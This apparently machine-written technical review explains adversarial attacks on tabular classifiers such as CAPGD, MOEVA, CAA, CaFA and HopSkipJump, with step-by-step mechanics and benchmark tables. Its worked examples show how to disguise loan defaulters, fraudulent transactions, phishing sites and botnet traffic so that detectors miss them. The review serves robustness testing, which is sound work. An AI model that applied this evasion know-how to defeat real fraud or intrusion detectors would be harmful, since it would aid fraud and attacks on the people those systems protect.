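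Rules with an "or", such as a loan term that must be 36 or 60 months, cause a different problem. The penalty rises to 12 at 48 months, then falls again as the term approaches 60. Its gradient therefore pushes an attack that starts at 36 back toward 36, and the attack will usually stay there even if a 60-month loan would fool the model.

### CAPGD step by step

Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) uses the same loss as CPGD but updates the input differently. Much of its method comes from the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack. The tester sets only the number of iterations.

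CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget. The original row satisfies every rule, but the attack may get stuck close to it. A random start may already be past an obstacle like the one between 36 and 60 months.

Each iteration begins with an ordinary gradient step of size η, followed by the projection Π back into the budget:

z = Π( x + η · ∇L(x) )

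CAPGD then adds momentum, which mixes this step with the previous move:

x_new = R( Π( x + 0.75 (z − x) + 0.25 (x − x_previous) ) )

R is the repair operator, explained below. Suppose the last iteration moved a scaled income from 0.20 to 0.30 and the gradient step would now take it to 0.50. Before any repair, the new value is 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475. Momentum reduces zigzagging when successive gradients point in different directions.

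The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. At preset checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since.

The version above follows the paper's formula. The paper's prose reverses the 75% condition, which would shorten the steps just when the attack is going well. With ten iterations, the checkpoints fall at step 3 and at every step from 5 onward. Since 75% of three steps is 2.25, one step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve the step size, and the same is true of the shorter intervals.

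Repair deals with equations, which a gradient step almost never satisfies exactly. When a rule has the form "feature = expression", the operator computes the expression and sets the feature to the result. FGSM left the bank's loan applicant with $10,000 of card debt, no other debt and a listed total debt of $16,000. Repair would change the total to $10,000.

The operator respects ranges, fixed features and data types, but it can break other relations. If the bank also caps total debt at a share of income, the recomputed total may exceed the cap. Repair can also push a row outside the perturbation budget. The next projection brings the row back by shrinking all the changes in proportion. This keeps sums correct, because any point between two rows with correct totals also has a correct total. But it breaks ratios, such as Lending Club's rule that one column equals a second divided by a third,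 so repair has to run again after each projection.

At the end, an altered row counts as a success only if it fools the model, satisfies every rule and lies within the budget.

### Results on four datasets

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) compares CAPGD with CPGD and an older attack, LowProFool, on five neural networks. Of these, TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs features against each other. RLN regularises each weight separately, STG learns to switch features off, and VIME learns partly by filling in missing values. The datasets contain phishing web addresses, Lending Club loans, hospital patients (WiDS) and botnet traffic (CTU).

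The attacks had an L2 budget of 0.5 and targeted only correctly classified rows from one critical class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or loans that went bad. An invalid result counted as a correct classification, so impossible rows could not lower the robust accuracy. For each of three datasets, the table shows the models with the lowest and highest robust accuracy under CAPGD. For CTU, it shows all five models.

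| Dataset and model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| Patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| Patients, STG | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 65.1% |
| Botnet, all five models | 95.1–97.8% | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

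Across all datasets and models, CPGD successfully attacked 132 rows and LowProFool 3. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and 6,597 more. A tester who relied on CPGD would have judged TabTransformer almost immune to phishing attacks.

CPGD's step schedule may explain much of its failure. At iteration k out of K, its step is

η = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Both attacks ran for ten iterations. Ten divided by seven rounds down to 1, so the step shrinks tenfold every time, from 0.1ε to 0.01ε to 0.001ε, and the whole series adds up to about 0.11ε. If the code scales each gradient to length 1, as L2 attacks usually do, CPGD's gradient steps could cover only a ninth of the budget. Short steps had weakened PGD in the same way in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on network traffic. With more iterations or a slower decay, CPGD might have done considerably better.

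The paper tests which parts of CAPGD matter by removing them one at a time. TabNet's robust accuracy rises from 10.2% to 42.3% on the patient data without step halving, from 19.3% to 29.7% on the phishing data without the random start, and from 6.3% to 33.1% on the loan data without the start from the original row. Removing repair makes a clear difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rises to 30.4%. That makes sense if the loan rules include equations and the rules for the other datasets are mostly inequalities.

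### Why CAPGD failed on botnet traffic

The CTU data have 756 features, 432 of which an attacker can change, and 360 constraints. Two of the constraints are equations, one for packets sent and one for packets received. Each involves 90 features and requires two ways of adding up the packets to give the same total. Another 34 limit the average packet to 1,500 bytes. The other 324 are comparisons, such as requiring that a minimum not exceed a maximum.

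The paper tests these groups separately. With only the packet-size limits enforced, CAPGD still cut VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 0.0% and TabNet's from 96.1% to 31.4%. The attack became less effective as more of the comparisons were enforced. TabNet's robust accuracy was 43.0% with a random tenth of them, 84.5% with half, and 95.3% with all of them.

A single packet equation stopped CAPGD on all five models. This may be because the repair rule works only when one feature stands alone on the left of an equation. Here both sides are sums, so the attack has to reach exact equality through gradient steps. A tester could rearrange the equation to leave one packet count alone on the left, which would let the repair rule recompute it. But the result might be negative or outside the permitted range, and it would also have to satisfy the comparisons.

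CAPGD's failure is therefore weak evidence that these networks are robust. MOEVA, a search attack that needs no gradient, cut TabNet's accuracy on the same data from 96.1% to 0.0% under all 360 constraints.

### What a change of category costs

Changing a one-hot encoded category moves an input by an L2 distance of about 1.41, nearly three times the budget in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The paper justifies that budget by describing L2 distance as suitable for both numbers and categories. If the software measures distance over the one-hot columns, however, no successful example in the test changed a category, and the results describe robustness to numerical changes only.

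If the software leaves categories out of the distance, the attack could change any number of them without increasing it. The paper doesn't specify which calculation it used, and the choice matters most for the loan data, where one-hot encoding expands 28 features into 47 columns. A tester can check by giving the software's distance function two rows that differ only in housing. A result of 1.41 means both changed one-hot entries count, 1 means the switch counts once, and 0 means it isn't counted.

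Numeric features with few possible values raise the same issue. If scaling sets 36 months to 0 and 60 months to 1, switching the loan term is a change of 1, which is also too large for the attack to make. A count from 0 to 20, scaled the same way, could still move by ten units if nothing else changed.

### Weights, probabilities and linked features

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers that describe 61 attacks on tables. Of the 19 gradient attacks, 13 adapt image methods such as PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. These counts don't measure how well the attacks work. The reviewers infer that small changes to existing attacks may be enough in many situations, but that categorical features and complicated relations between features often need specialised methods. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* has three authors,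 all of whom also worked on the review.

LowProFool, one of the 13, dates from 2019. It adds a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner loss for changing features, with higher weights for those most closely correlated with the outcome. If income has a weight of 0.8 and the type of phone contract 0.1, changing scaled income by 0.1 adds the same penalty as changing the contract column by 0.8. The weights steer the attack away from columns that a loan officer would probably check first.

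This may make a change harder to notice, but it doesn't make the row valid. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists LowProFool as supporting only continuous features and no relations between them. Since the test counted invalid rows as failures, LowProFool's three successes don't show how many predictions it can change without the rules.

PCAA is a probabilistic attack on categories rather than a direct adaptation of an image method. It represents a possible change as a set of probabilities over the categories and estimates how the expected loss changes with them. Suppose the loss is 0.4 if the applicant rents, 1.2 if he owns and 1.8 if he has a mortgage. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the expected loss is 0.90. Moving 0.1 of probability from "rent" to "mortgage" raises it to 1.04. The probabilities can vary smoothly, but a category drawn from them at the end is always a real one, which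 avoids the fractional categories that FGSM produces. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists the method as handling only categories and no relations between features.

FENCE handles relations more directly. It groups linked features into families, finds the feature with the largest gradient, and updates that feature together with those that depend on it. In the loan record, raising card debt by $2,000 would raise total debt by $2,000 in the same step, so the attack would not need a penalty to correct the total. However, someone has to work out the dependencies for each kind of data, and a feature in several relations may need adjusting in more than one way.

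CAPGD was not compared with FENCE, even though the tests used a version of the CTU botnet data that FENCE's developers had prepared, and Dyrmishi and colleagues list FENCE's code as public. The claim that CAPGD succeeds wherever the other gradient attacks do therefore applies only to CPGD and LowProFool. It is unclear whether FENCE would succeed on the botnet data where CAPGD failed.

### Mining the rules from the data

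All these methods depend on someone knowing the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses database software to extract them from the training rows. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of comparisons that should never all hold for a pair of rows. In the loan data, one constraint could be that an applicant whose card debt and other debt are both no higher than another applicant's cannot have a higher total debt.

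This would catch the row with $10,000 of card debt, no other debt and a total of $16,000 if the training data included someone with $12,000 of card debt, $1,000 of other debt and a total of $13,000. Smaller errors are harder to catch. A total of $10,500 would pass unless an applicant in the training data had at least $10,000 of card debt and a total below $10,500. The mined rule only approximates the sum, and how closely it does so depends on the training rows.

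CaFA accepts rules with a violation rate of up to 1%, so that one badly entered record does not eliminate a genuine rule. Checking an altered row against every training row under every rule would take too long, so CaFA keeps only the highest-ranked rules and a selection of rows to compare against. Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of rules by completeness, the share of real test rows it accepts, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken rows it rejects. They create the broken rows by violating hand-written rules, so evaluating the automatically mined rules still takes some expert knowledge.

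Mining a dataset for constraints can't show which features an attacker is able to change. For example, a dataset full of 25-year-olds doesn't show that a 40-year-old applicant can't become 25, so the tester still has to list the fixed features.

TabPGD takes steps in proportion to each feature's range. For categories, it adds up the gradients over iterations and selects the category with the largest total. With the earlier housing gradient of (−0.5, 0.3, 0.9), it switches directly from "rent" to "mortgage" without creating (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). It also rounds whole-number features after each step. The default budget is a thirtieth of a feature's range, or two years for ages from 18 to 78, and each step is a hundredth of the budget. Rounding undoes a step of 0.02 years, so an implementation has to carry the fractions forward or the ages will hardly change.

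The budget applies only to numbers and ordered values. A change of category instead counts once towards L0, the number of altered features, so it doesn't use up an L2 budget shared with numerical changes. CaFA tries to minimise L0 by running TabPGD repeatedly and, after each run, freezing the feature that contributes least to the attack. But even one change can alter the correct answer. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" could rightly turn an approval into a refusal.

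If the altered row breaks a mined rule, CaFA passes it to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. CaFA keeps most of the row fixed and lets the solver change only the features that appear in the fewest rules, using binary search to keep the number of these features as small as possible. Any solution satisfies the mined rules, whereas a penalty only encourages this. But the solver doesn't use the model's prediction, so its corrections can undo the attack. Changing few features reduces that risk.

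Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets and two kinds of neural network. They report that it produced more successful examples that satisfied the rules than earlier attacks did, with fewer and smaller changes. However, they mostly judged validity by the same kind of mined rules that CaFA enforces, which gives it an advantage. In a separate phishing test, CaFA's valid examples were easier to turn into real web pages than those of earlier methods, which is somewhat reassuring. The comparison included CPGD but not the newer CAPGD, so it does not show whether CaFA or CAPGD is stronger.

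TabPGD reached a success rate of 87.6% when its adversarial examples had to satisfy mined rules, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work by Sheatsley and colleagues using the same type of rules. They had found that few adversarial examples survived this requirement and argued that such rules make models more robust. TabPGD's higher success rate shows that at least part of this apparent robustness came from using a weak attack.

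### What later studies kept and changed

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD to a newer type of model. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables, then classify a new row using labelled examples supplied with it. The study also uses CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then a search attack.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) proposes a replacement based on diffusion, a technique that generates data by gradually removing noise. The method refines altered rows to bring them closer to satisfying the constraints. On a version of the loan data, CAPGD reduced robust accuracy to 30.8% but had a constraint violation score of 157.8. The paper reports that its method fooled the network about as well and followed the rules much more closely. The violation score does not show how many rows broke a rule.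 Because the paper reports accuracy and violations separately, the 30.8% may count invalid rows as successful attacks, which the 2024 test of CAPGD did not.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) introduces CAPX, which looks for one change that fools a model when added to many rows. An attacker could compute such a change once and reuse it on records they have not seen. CAPX had a higher success rate and needed less computing time than two earlier methods: UAP, an image attack, and ConAML, which changes independent features and then adjusts those that depend on them. The comparison did not include any version of CAPGD, so it gives no reason to replace CAPGD for attacking rows one at a time.

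## Search attacks on tables, alone and combined with gradients

A search attack changes a record, queries the model, keeps the changes that help, and repeats. It can change a 36-month loan directly to a 60-month one, while a gradient attack has to pass through terms that the lender doesn't offer. Because a search attack needs no derivative, it can also handle rules that have no useful gradient, but it usually takes far more queries than a gradient attack.

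### MOEVA: breeding altered records

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which means that it keeps a population of candidates, recombines them, alters them at random and discards the worst. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, introduced it together with CPGD. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a likely defaulter could pass as a safe borrower. The attack then runs as follows:

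1. MOEVA fills the population with copies of the applicant's record. Copies worked better than random records in preliminary tests, because the original satisfies every rule.
2. It picks pairs of parents, cuts both rows at the same two points and swaps the sections in between.
3. It mutates the resulting children by randomly altering features that the attacker can change, while keeping each one within its permitted range.
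4. It computes three numbers for each record: the predicted probability of default, the distance from the original, and the sum of the constraint penalties that CPGD also uses.
5. It selects the next generation and returns to step 2.

All three numbers should be as low as possible, but MOEVA doesn't add them together. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Take these candidates:

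| Candidate | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 |

A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. MOEVA first keeps the records that no other record dominates, here A and B, then fills any remaining places from the next-best group, favoring variety. B breaks a rule, but a later mutation might repair it.

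Keeping the objectives separate prevents a large penalty from outweighing the classification loss, as it can in CPGD. The columns' units still affect the third objective because it adds the penalties together.

MOEVA is a score-based attack because it needs the model's probabilities. On a neural network trained on the Lending Club loans, ordinary PGD changed 22.2% of the predictions, but none of the altered records was valid. CPGD succeeded with valid records in 9.85% of cases and MOEVA in 97.48%. On the botnet data, the success rate was 0% for both gradient attacks and 100% for MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues also tried repairing PGD's output with a solver, as CaFA later did with its own gradient attack. The solver either found no valid record within the budget or returned one that the network classified correctly.

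The same experiments show that a rule can stop a gradient attack without protecting the model much. Simonetto and colleagues added columns to the data, each equal to 1 if exactly one of two important features was at or above its average. An attacker had to keep these columns correct, but the "exactly one" condition has no useful gradient. On the loan data, CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to 0%, while MOEVA's fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%.

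On the botnet data, adding columns cut MOEVA's success rate from 100% to 0%. The other columns fully determine the added ones, so an attack could recompute them after every mutation, just as CAPGD's repair step recomputes a total. The 0% may therefore reflect only MOEVA's lack of such a step, rather than a complete defence.

### Putting a price on each change

MOEVA measures a change by its distance from the original, which may have little to do with how hard the change is to make. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) instead measures a change by its cost to the attacker. Its search uses a graph in which each point is a possible record and two points are connected if their records differ in exactly one feature. Each connection has a cost, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its connections. The search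 only tries numerical values on a chosen grid, so it can miss an adversarial example that lies between grid points.

Their attack, Universal Greedy, repeatedly makes the change that moves the model's score furthest per unit of cost. Suppose a fraud detector gives a transaction a fraud probability of 0.90 and blocks anything above 0.50. The fraudster has three options:

| Change | Price | Fall in fraud probability | Fall per dollar |
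|---|---|---|---|
| New email domain | $1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Different device | $10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Different card type | $20 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

If the effects are additive, the attack makes all three changes in that order. The probability falls to 0.85, then 0.65, then 0.35, at a total cost of $31. Changing only the device and the card would have been enough, lowering the probability to 0.40 for $30.

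An exhaustive search that always extends the cheapest route finds the $30 solution, but it takes much longer. In tests on TabNet, Universal Greedy's attacks cost on average 1.03 times the minimum. Across all models the median was 1, but the average was 1.80 because attacks on a few records cost over 100 times more than necessary.

Once changes have prices, a tester can ask whether an attack is worth making. Kireev and colleagues define its utility as

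utility = gain from fooling the model − cost of the changes

and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches a chosen margin. Paying $31 makes sense for a $200 transaction but not for a $25 one. With a margin of zero, each record therefore has its own budget, equal to what the attacker stands to gain from it.

An attack's success rate can be much lower when the attacker must avoid losing money. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, where an attacker can buy likes, retweets and older accounts, Universal Greedy disguised 87.0% of the correctly classified accounts with no limit on spending, but only 21.6% without losing money. The gap was smaller on card transactions, at 68.2% and 56.2%. All four figures are averages over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet.

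Measuring attackers' profit can also change how well a defence appears to work. On home-loan data, one model trained to withstand attacks up to a fixed cost let some attackers profit more than the undefended model did. Its training had treated every record as equally valuable.

Kireev and colleagues compared their search with a version of PGD they adapted to the same prices. On TabNet, the search succeeded more often and at lower cost, even when PGD had 1,000 steps. But they made the problem fairly easy for a greedy method, because they let the attacker change only three features of a card transaction and avoided features that depend on each other. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at a time instead of one made almost no difference to the success rate, but this may not hold for data with hundreds of linked columns.

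They also count any affordable, feasible record that fools the model as a success, even if the correct answer has changed. This hardly matters for fraud, since a stolen card is still stolen when the thief switches phones, but it matters for loans.

### Copying the patterns in real records

In the graph search, someone has to list the permitted changes and their costs. A2PM (Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method) instead takes the permitted values from the data. According to *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), it learns, for each class of record, the interval in which an individual feature lies and which combinations of values occur across several features.

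Suppose the recorded connections of one kind of intrusion last between 2 and 90 seconds and use UDP with only two connection states. A2PM can then vary the duration within that interval, and it can switch a record to UDP only in combination with one of those two states. This prevents impossible pairs of categories. But intervals don't enforce arithmetic, so a packet total could still differ from the sum of its parts. A2PM also can't produce a rare but genuine combination that is missing from the data.

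A2PM keeps altering a malicious record until the model misclassifies it or the attempts run out. It leaves harmless traffic alone because an attacher has no reason to disguise it. The 2023 study allowed 30 attempts per record, while *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15, so a model could look more robust in the later study only because the attack stopped sooner. The stopping rule depends only on the predicted label, so A2PM can run on both neural networks and random forests. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022), which introduced the method, tested it on one of each.

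### Running the fast attack first

Gradient and search attacks often succeed on different records, so the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines them. It runs CAPGD on every record that the model classifies correctly, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails.

Running CAPGD before MOEVA saves time. CAPGD takes ten gradient steps from each of two starting points, while MOEVA, with its usual settings, creates 100 children in each of 100 generations, which takes 10,000 model predictions per record.

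*Constrained Adaptive Attack* compares the two attacks, their combination and BF*, a graph search from the same line of work as Universal Greedy. The table shows robust accuracy for seven of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, followed by running times.

| Dataset and model | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 93.2% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 s | 17 s |
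| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 93.2% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 90 s | 73 s |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 52.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s | 57 s |
| Patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 73.1% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 s | 116 s |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |

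The paper's results are split fairly evenly between gradient attacks and search, although it describes gradient attacks on tables as faster but less successful. CAPGD, the gradient attack, left a lower robust accuracy than MOEVA, the search attack, in ten of the 20 combinations. MOEVA left a lower one in eight, and they tied in two. A few of the differences are too small to mean much, but on the patient data CAPGD was ahead on all five models.

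CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in every combination except STG on the loan data, where BF* lowered accuracy slightly more. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA, but slightly slower on the botnet data, where CAPGD's attacks all failed and MOEVA still had to process every record.

BF* did poorly for reasons that don't apply to graph search in general. It doesn't support relations between features, and the test counted invalid records as failures. It also split each numerical feature into 150 values. A record with 63 such features has more than 9,000 neighbours, so the limit of 100 search steps covered very little of the graph. Even so, one run on the patient data took nearly three hours (10,472 seconds).

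The most striking result is for TabNet on botnet traffic, where CAPGD failed completely but MOEVA fooled the model on every record. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 constraints, whose penalties can pull a gradient attack in conflicting directions. The packet equations probably add to the problem. A gradient step changes many features at once and so immediately breaks these equations, whereas MOEVA can mutate other features and leave the packet counts alone. BF* supports this explanation. It changes one feature at a time and ignores the equations, yet it cut TabNet's accuracy to 13.0%, so it must be able to reach some valid adversarial examples without having to balance the equations.

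### How long to keep searching

At MOEVA's usual setting of 100 generations, three of the five botnet models still looked robust. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* repeated the test with different search budgets:

| Model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
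| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

A test stopped at 100 generations would have reported 94.0% robust accuracy for RLN, even though an attacker with more time could fool the model on every record. Raising ε from 0.5 to 5 also left RLN at 94.0%, so the attack was limited by the number of generations rather than the allowed distance. Increasing CAPGD's iterations from ten to 100 did not change robust accuracy for any of the five models on this dataset, and lowered it by less than four percentage points on the others.

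TabTransformer and STG may really be robust on this data, but MOEVA can also get stuck. If a very confident network gives exactly the same probability to every nearby record, the misclassification objective has the same value for all of them, so MOEVA can't use it to select better mutations. A tester can check for this by comparing the scores of a few hundred mutated records.

A larger ε can also make an attack less effective. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy under CAA rose from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5. Every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the model can't have become harder to fool, and the attack must have searched the larger space less well. A tester who runs several budgets can count each success at a smaller budget as a success at the larger ones.

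The search budget also affects how effective a defence appears. Adversarial training, which includes altered records in the training data, gave RLN a robust accuracy of 97.1% on botnet traffic under CAA. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the undefended RLN kept 94.0% at the same setting and fell to 0% at 1,000 generations. In the 2021 tests on loans, MOEVA reached a success rate of 84% after 12 generations against an undefended network but needed about 100 against defended ones, so stopping early would have made those defences look much better than they were.

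Another weakness of the 2024 comparison is that it measures accuracy only on the critical class, so a model that labels every address as phishing would score 100% under any attack. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on phishing addresses rose from 93.4% to 99.5% without an attack and from 11.0% to 91.8% under CAA. TabNet may have become more robust, or it may just label more addresses as phishing. Its accuracy on legitimate addresses would help show which explanation is right.

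### Models that classify from examples

CAA is also the standard attack in TabularBench, a benchmark for deep models on tables. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that all the deep models tested in TabularBench were vulnerable to attacks that respected the rules of the data. The 2025 study reused TabularBench's trained models and three of its datasets, and added two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

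Both models are transformers pretrained on synthetic tables. For each new row, the study gave them a context of up to 10,000 labelled examples. The attacker knew the model's parameters and the context but could alter only the new row.

| Dataset and model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
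| Loans, TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| Patients, TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| Patients, TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |

Under CAPGD alone, TabICL is the most robust phishing detector of the seven neural networks in the study, with STG second. Under CAA, TabICL drops to fourth, far behind STG and below TabPFNv2. CAPGD found fewer than a fifth of the records on which CAA could fool TabICL, but more than two-thirds of those for TabPFNv2, so the gradient attack understated TabICL's weakness much more. The ranking of these two foundation models also depends on the attack for the other two datasets. TabPFNv2 leads TabICL on both under CAPGD, but under CAA it falls slightly behind on loans and is practically level on patients.

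Even the 20.2% is probably too high. Adversarial examples that CAA had made for RLN reduced TabICL's robust accuracy on phishing to 17.5%, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples. A longer search would probably have found more, since increasing the number of generations from 50 to 200 more than halved robust accuracy on phishing for both foundation models. Extra CAPGD iterations had little effect.

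The study left out the botnet data, where search had made the biggest difference, because the foundation models accept at most 500 features. It also ran each model with one estimator instead of the default four, for more control over the attack. This hardly affected accuracy on unattacked data, but the study doesn't show that the default versions are equally vulnerable.

### When the attacker sees only the label

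MOEVA and Universal Greedy need the model's scores, and CAA also needs its gradients, but a rejected applicant usually sees neither. HopSkipJump needs only the model's predicted labels, but on tables its altered records need a repair step like the one in AURORA.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a label-only attack for records that mix numbers and categories. The attack ranks features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and changes the influential ones more often. It moves numeric values by random steps within their permitted range and replaces categories with other real categories. It increases the step size until the predicted label changes, which gives it one record on each side of the model's decision boundary.

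A binary search then narrows the gap. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with a scaled income of 0.20 and accepts the same applicant at 0.60. The attack tries 0.40, then 0.30 or 0.50 depending on the model's decision, and continues until the refused and accepted incomes are almost equal. A category has no midpoint, so the attack moves it to the nearest permitted value in an ordering based on SHAP. Finally, the attack moves features back towards their original values one at a time and keeps each reversal that leaves the prediction wrong.

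Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 95% for all 40 combinations of eight models, including XGBoost and TabPFN, and five datasets. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because some of the changes may alter the correct answer. In the Balance-Scale dataset, the model predicts which way a scale tips from the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. The side with a weight of 2 at distance 3 goes down against a weight of 5 at distance 1, because 2 × 3 is more than 5 × 1. If an attack reduces the first weight to 1, the scale tips the other way, and a model that changes its prediction is right. Another dataset contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, where changing a single square can change who won.

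On credit-card approvals, the success rates range from 95.7% to 100%, but the results don't include how far the attack moved the records. Without a limit on distance, an attacker could replace a rejected application with a copy of an approved one and succeed every time. The attack also takes more queries than the reported three to ten iterations, because the binary search and the final reversals each query the model repeatedly, and SHAP needs many predictions of its own. To see whether the method improves on HopSkipJump or A2PM, a tester would have to run all three with the same distance limit and number of queries.

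## Attacks on tree models, which have no usable gradient

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, combines the outputs of many decision trees. MOEVA and A2PM can attack tree ensembles because they don't need a derivative. Testers also use black-box attacks designed for image networks, but some of these depend on a derivative even though they don't request it from the model.

### Why the slope is zero

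Suppose a bank's model is a single tree with one split. It assigns a default probability of 0.8 to applicants with a monthly income below 3,000 and 0.2 to everyone else. If the bank refuses an applicant who earns 2,900, raising the income by 1 or by 50 leaves the output at 0.8, so the derivative is zero. The derivative is also zero at every other income except 3,000, where the output jumps and no derivative exists.

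An attacker who can't compute a derivative can estimate it with a finite difference, which divides the change in output by a small change h in the input:

(f(income + h) − f(income)) / h

With h = 1, the estimate for this applicant is (0.8 − 0.8)/1 = 0. With h = 200, it is (0.2 − 0.8)/200 = −0.003, which correctly shows that a higher income lowers the predicted risk. The estimate is useful only if the split lies within h of the applicant's income.

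Real ensembles have many more steps. For example, 200 trees of depth 6 have up to 12,600 splits, so a small change to a feature may well cross one. But the output is still flat between neighbouring splits.

### Three black-box attacks

ZOO (zeroth order optimization) estimates the gradient with finite differences, one feature at a time. *ZOO* (2017) introduced the attack for image networks, whose outputs change smoothly, and reported results comparable to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The version that Rajhans and Khawarev ran on tables moves each feature according to the sign of its estimate. They say this amounts to random noise where the model's output is flat. But by their formula, a feature with an estimate of zero shouldn't move, because zero has no sign.

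Square Attack, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack, comes from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the loss improves, and tries smaller squares over time. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the attack always uses the full perturbation budget and that squares suit convolutional image networks.

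Column order in a table is usually arbitrary, so squares have no such advantage there. But using the full budget helps against trees. With a budget of 200, one step takes the applicant from 2,900 to 3,100, past the split. A full step can also overshoot. If the model erred only between 3,000 and 3,050, a jump to 3,100 would miss the error.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, base their attack on a way to estimate a gradient direction from labels alone at the decision boundary. With the details that *Back in Black* (2021) gives, the attack runs as follows:

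1. It adds random noise to the record until the label changes. Here, that might give an income of 4,100.
2. It runs a binary search between the altered record and the original, closing in on 3,000.
3. It makes small random changes around the boundary and records the label for each. Comparing the changes that lead to approval with those that lead to refusal gives a direction.
4. It moves in that direction, searches for the boundary again, and repeats.

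This works on a tree because the label does change at the boundary, even though the output is flat on both sides.

### Two very different scores for one model

Rajhans and Khawarev ran the three attacks on XGBoost and random forests trained on four security datasets. The table shows the models' robustness index, which is their average accuracy over the range of budgets. A stronger attack produces a lower index.

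| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
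| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

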